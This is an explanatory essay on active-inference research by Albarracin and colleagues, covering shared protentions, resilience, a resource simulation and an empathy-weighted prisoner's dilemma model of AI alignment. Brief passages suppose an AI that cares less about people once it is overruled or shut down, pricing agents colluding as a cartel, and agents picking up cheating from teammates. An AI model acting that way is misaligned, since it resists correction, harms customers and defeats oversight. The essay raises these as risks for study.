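*Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Edmund Husserl's account of how people experience time. For Husserl, the present moment includes a trace of what has just happened and an anticipation, which he called *protention*, of what is about to happen. Protention is not a deliberate forecast. It is the kind of anticipation that lets two people carrying a sofa downstairs each shift their grip just before the other turns.

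The group locates protentions in the background knowledge of a generative model, not in its explicit predictions. People who live among the same cues acquire similar background knowledge. In the paper's example, you see someone in a white lab coat outside a hospital and guess they are a doctor, because you assume the coat means the same to them as it does to you. The group adds that people's own models include models of one another, so each person anticipates what the others are about to think.

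The paper uses sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics about fitting local information into a whole, to define when a group shares protentions. Suppose Ana has a map of a building's kitchen and hall, and Ben has a map of its hall and garden. The two maps can be combined into one as long as they show the hall the same way. In the paper, the agents' generative models play the role of the maps, and the agents share protentions if their models fit together in this way.

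This is alignment in the sense of agreement between agents. A crowd waiting on the wrong platform would pass the test.

In the published peer reviews of *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, one reviewer, a self-described fan of active inference, objected that the paper had no empirical evidence and doubted that its mathematics would suit real social life. The group largely agreed about the evidence and added that the proposal "does not provide a specific testable model yet". They defended the mathematics, which comes from category theory, by saying that it can describe any mathematical structure an agent might have. Because category theory is so general, using it does not tell us which structure agents do have. A second reviewer pointed out that much of what happens in a group depends on expectations that its members do not share.

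Daniel Friedman, the Institute's president, is a co-author, but there is no record of a session on the paper at the Institute.

### Looking after a resource

Albarracin did bring the sustainability work to the Institute, in the talk at the fourth Symposium. The paper behind it, *Sustainability under Active Inference* (2024), which Albarracin wrote with Maxwell Ramstead and six others, defines well-being as a good fit between an agent's model and its surroundings, both now and in the future. Resilience is the ability to maintain well-being under threat, and it takes three forms, which the paper illustrates with a person living in a forest:

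- *Inertia* is resistance to change. The person is sure where to find food and shelter and carries on despite disturbances.
- *Elasticity* is the ability to recover. When a food source fails for a season, the person finds another and returns to a steady supply.
- *Plasticity* is the ability to change the model itself. When a new predator appears, the person adds it to their picture of the forest.

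Sustainability is a steady state in which resilience at each level, from the individual to the ecosystem, supports resilience at the others. The paper argues that individual resilience is not enough. Someone who met every shortage by cutting down more trees would be resilient only until the forest was gone.

The paper proposes measuring well-being by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By that measure alone, a person who correctly foresees their own starvation has high well-being. The paper's other measure, free energy, avoids this because the model also contains preferences, so starvation counts as surprising. The definition of well-being therefore depends heavily on preferences, which the modeller must supply.

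Albarracin, Hipolito and colleagues (2024) simulated part of this in *Modeling Sustainable Resource Management using Active Inference*. A single agent lives in a room with food and either eats or waits at each step. Eating lowers the food supply by one level and raises the agent's satiety by one, while waiting does the reverse. Both levels run from 0 to 2. The agent strongly prefers to be full, has no preference about how much food is left, and plans three steps ahead.

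Agents that could not learn died because they either didn't eat or ate until nothing was left. Agents that learned the effects of their actions soon began to alternate between eating and waiting, and survived all ten steps. When food grew back at half the speed and hunger also changed at a different rate, learners still survived the full run, while the others lasted about three steps. Learners that planned only one step ahead soon died. Agents that began completely certain of false beliefs ate at every step until they starved. In some conditions, these agents had too much inertia for even learning to save them.

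In the comparison of survival times, both kinds of agent started with random beliefs about what eating and waiting do, and only the learners could correct those beliefs. The simulation therefore shows that an agent with a wrong model dies if it cannot revise that model, but not that an agent with a correct model would need to learn anything in order to live sustainably.

The agent also saves food only for itself, since nobody else can take what it leaves. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they also acknowledge that the food can never run out permanently. It is unclear whether the Symposium talk covered the simulation. The abstract book by Kiefer and colleagues also names Inês Hipólito, the simulation's second author, as a contributor.

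### Explaining decisions

An AI system that shares resources with people may have to explain its choices to them. In *Designing Explainable Artificial Intelligence with Active Inference* (2023), Albarracin and colleagues propose that a system could model its own reasoning and use that model to report how it reached a decision. Wilson, Constant and Albarracin (2026), in *Active Inference*, set three criteria for agency in AI. An agent must act on beliefs and desires, its actions must make sense given its model of the world, and they must be explainable, meaning traceable to its internal states. Tracing an action is easy in the food simulation, where the programmers labelled every state. It would be much harder in a large system that learned its own states, and the system's model of its reasoning could be as mistaken as a person's account of their own motives. There is no record that Albarracin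 presented either paper at the Institute.

### Giving weight to a partner's interests

Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, simulate two agents that can each gain at the other's expense. The paper states that Albarracin conceived and supervised the study, implemented the model and ran the simulations. It lists Albarracin's affiliations as UQAM and Sheffield Hallam University, not VERSES. One co-author, Hongju Pae, is affiliated with the Institute, but there is no record of the paper being presented there.

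The agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, usually for 100 rounds. In each round both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and they score points as follows:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 each | Agent 0, partner 5 |
| Agent defects | Agent 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

An agent that cares only about its own points will defect, because defecting scores more whatever its partner does. If both agents defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

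After each round, the agent updates its estimates of how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates, how consistent it is and how much it cares about others. It uses these estimates to predict the partner's next move. Early on, when it has little to go on, it relies more on a default assumption about the partner. It then scores each of its own possible actions by combining two expected free energies:

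$$G_{\text{social}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

The empathy weight λ runs from 0, for an agent that considers only its own outcomes, to 1, for one that considers only its partner's. The agent also values actions that would help it learn more about its partner. It usually picks the action with the lower total, and its precision determines how consistently it does so.

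### A worked example

Suppose an agent simply adds up points, weighting its partner's by *w* and its own by 1 − *w*. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − *w*), so cooperating is better when *w* exceeds 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *w* exceeds 0.2.

An agent with a weight of 0.3 would cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, because it would lose one point to give a defector four, but two points to give a cooperator only three.

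If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, the advantage of cooperating is 5*w* − *p* − 1. With some randomness in the choice, the agent cooperates with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(5w-p-1)}}$$

where β is the agent's precision, which the paper's analysis of the threshold sets at 4. Two agents that were certain of each other's cooperation would then both cooperate in 25% of rounds at a weight of 0.4, 53% at 0.45 and 78% at 0.5. The rate would rise fastest at a weight of about 0.43.

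The paper defines its threshold as the point where mutual cooperation between two equally empathic agents rises fastest, which is 0.451. This is a little above 0.4 mainly because the agents sometimes choose at random and both must cooperate in the same round. The paper's agents also predict their partners in more detail than the agents in this example, so the figures don't match exactly.

### What the corrected analyses changed

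The group released a first version in February 2026 and a revised one in August. The corrected analyses changed several results.

| Question | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Where does mutual cooperation rise fastest? | At a λ of about 0.24 | At a λ of 0.451 |
| What does learning about a cooperative partner do? | Slightly reduces cooperation when λ is low | Modestly increases cooperation near the threshold |
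| What does planning further ahead do? | Reduces cooperation at moderate λ | Slightly reduces it between similar agents; greatly increases it against a partner that reciprocates |

The worked example suggests that the threshold moved because the first version assumed by default that the partner cared only about its own points and would therefore defect. With *p* at 0, the formula gives mutual cooperation in 25% of rounds at a weight of 0.2, 78% at 0.3 and 96% at 0.4. The first version's simulations of equally empathic agents gave about 26%, 78% and 97%.

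Agents that expected defection in every round, whatever had happened before, would thus have produced almost the same figures. This weakens the first version's claim that its agents recovered from defections through something like apology and forgiveness, because an agent that ignores the past will also usually cooperate again after a random defection.

The planning result matters more for AI safety. In the first version, planning three steps ahead instead of one cut mutual cooperation from 78% to 60% at a λ of 0.3, and the group wrote that this formalised the concern that more capable systems can be harder to align. The revised version adds a partner that plays tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. Cooperating now leads this partner to cooperate later, so an agent that looks further ahead cooperates much more and earns more. Planning makes agents more sensitive to the future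 they predict, which may favour either cooperation or defection.

One central result survived the revision. Agents that modelled their partners kept defecting against each other when λ was 0, while agents with the same ability to predict came to cooperate when λ was positive, so modelling a partner was not enough to produce cooperation.

### Exploitation

Unequal empathy leaves the more empathic agent open to exploitation. In one test, an agent with a λ of 0.6 played 100 rounds against each of several fixed strategies and cooperated at least 97% of the time with each. Against a partner that always defected, it earned nothing while the partner earned 5 points per round. Of the strategies tested, only tit-for-tat gave both sides a good outcome, at 2.98 points each.

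The agent predicted its partner's defections almost perfectly, and by its own scoring, cooperating was still the better choice. At a weight of 0.6, the partner's 5 points are worth 3 to the agent, while mutual defection is worth only 1. Better predictions would therefore not protect the agent, which would need some way to change how much weight it gives its partner's points.

Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ fall when a partner does not reciprocate, and say they are working on a version in which λ depends on the agent's own resources. Lowering λ when a partner fails to reciprocate might work well between equals, but it could be dangerous in an AI system that people need to correct. If the system treated being overruled or switched off as a defection, it would care less about people just when they were trying to control it.

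### From the game to AI alignment

Albarracin and colleagues conclude that developers should design and test prediction, planning and concern for others as separate parts of an AI system. Their results support this. The agents with a λ of 0 modelled their partners and defected anyway, which also shows why Da Costa and colleagues' proposal for an AI system that learns a person's model of the world depends on the added commitment that the system serve that person.

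The empathy model includes a commitment to the partner, but it gives the agents the table of points, so they never have to find out what their partner values. With real people, learning what they value is much of the difficulty, because their wishes are often vague and may conflict.

Someone also has to choose the weight λ, and a developer could not rely on a value tuned in one setting to work in another. In a simplified version of the model, agents with a λ of 0.3 that planned one step ahead cooperated in 78% of rounds with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but in only 17% with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

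Cooperation between agents can also harm everyone else. Two companies' pricing agents are in a prisoner's dilemma if each could gain by undercutting the other. If they cooperate, they form a cartel and customers pay more. The paper suggests extending this to larger groups by having each agent give equal weight to all the others, but someone would still have to decide who belongs to the group.

The agents are also very simple. They choose between two actions and observe each round's outcome without error. The number of plans doubles with every step they look ahead, so planning 20 steps ahead would require comparing more than a million plans. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that larger problems would need approximate methods, and they propose tests in simulated worlds where agents gather resources and choose partners.

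Even if the approach scaled up, the results would not be a strong reason to build AI with active inference, because Albarracin and colleagues accept that any system that separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcomes should behave the same way. They argue that the advantage of active inference is that it measures an agent's preferences, concern for others and curiosity in the same units. Using the same units makes the design tidier, but not necessarily safer.

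Most AI agents in use are built on language models, which have no single empathy weight for a developer to set. Researchers therefore have to study how these agents treat others mainly by watching what they do. To test whether cheating can spread between agents, for example, researchers could compare how often agents cheat when working alone with how often they cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it.

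If the second figure were much higher, the agents would have become more alike and less aligned with what people wanted from them. The empathy model cannot reproduce this change because its agents have a fixed λ, so they care just as much about others after watching a partner defect. The echo-chamber model comes closer because its agents influence one another through what they observe, but they pass on beliefs rather than ways of cheating.
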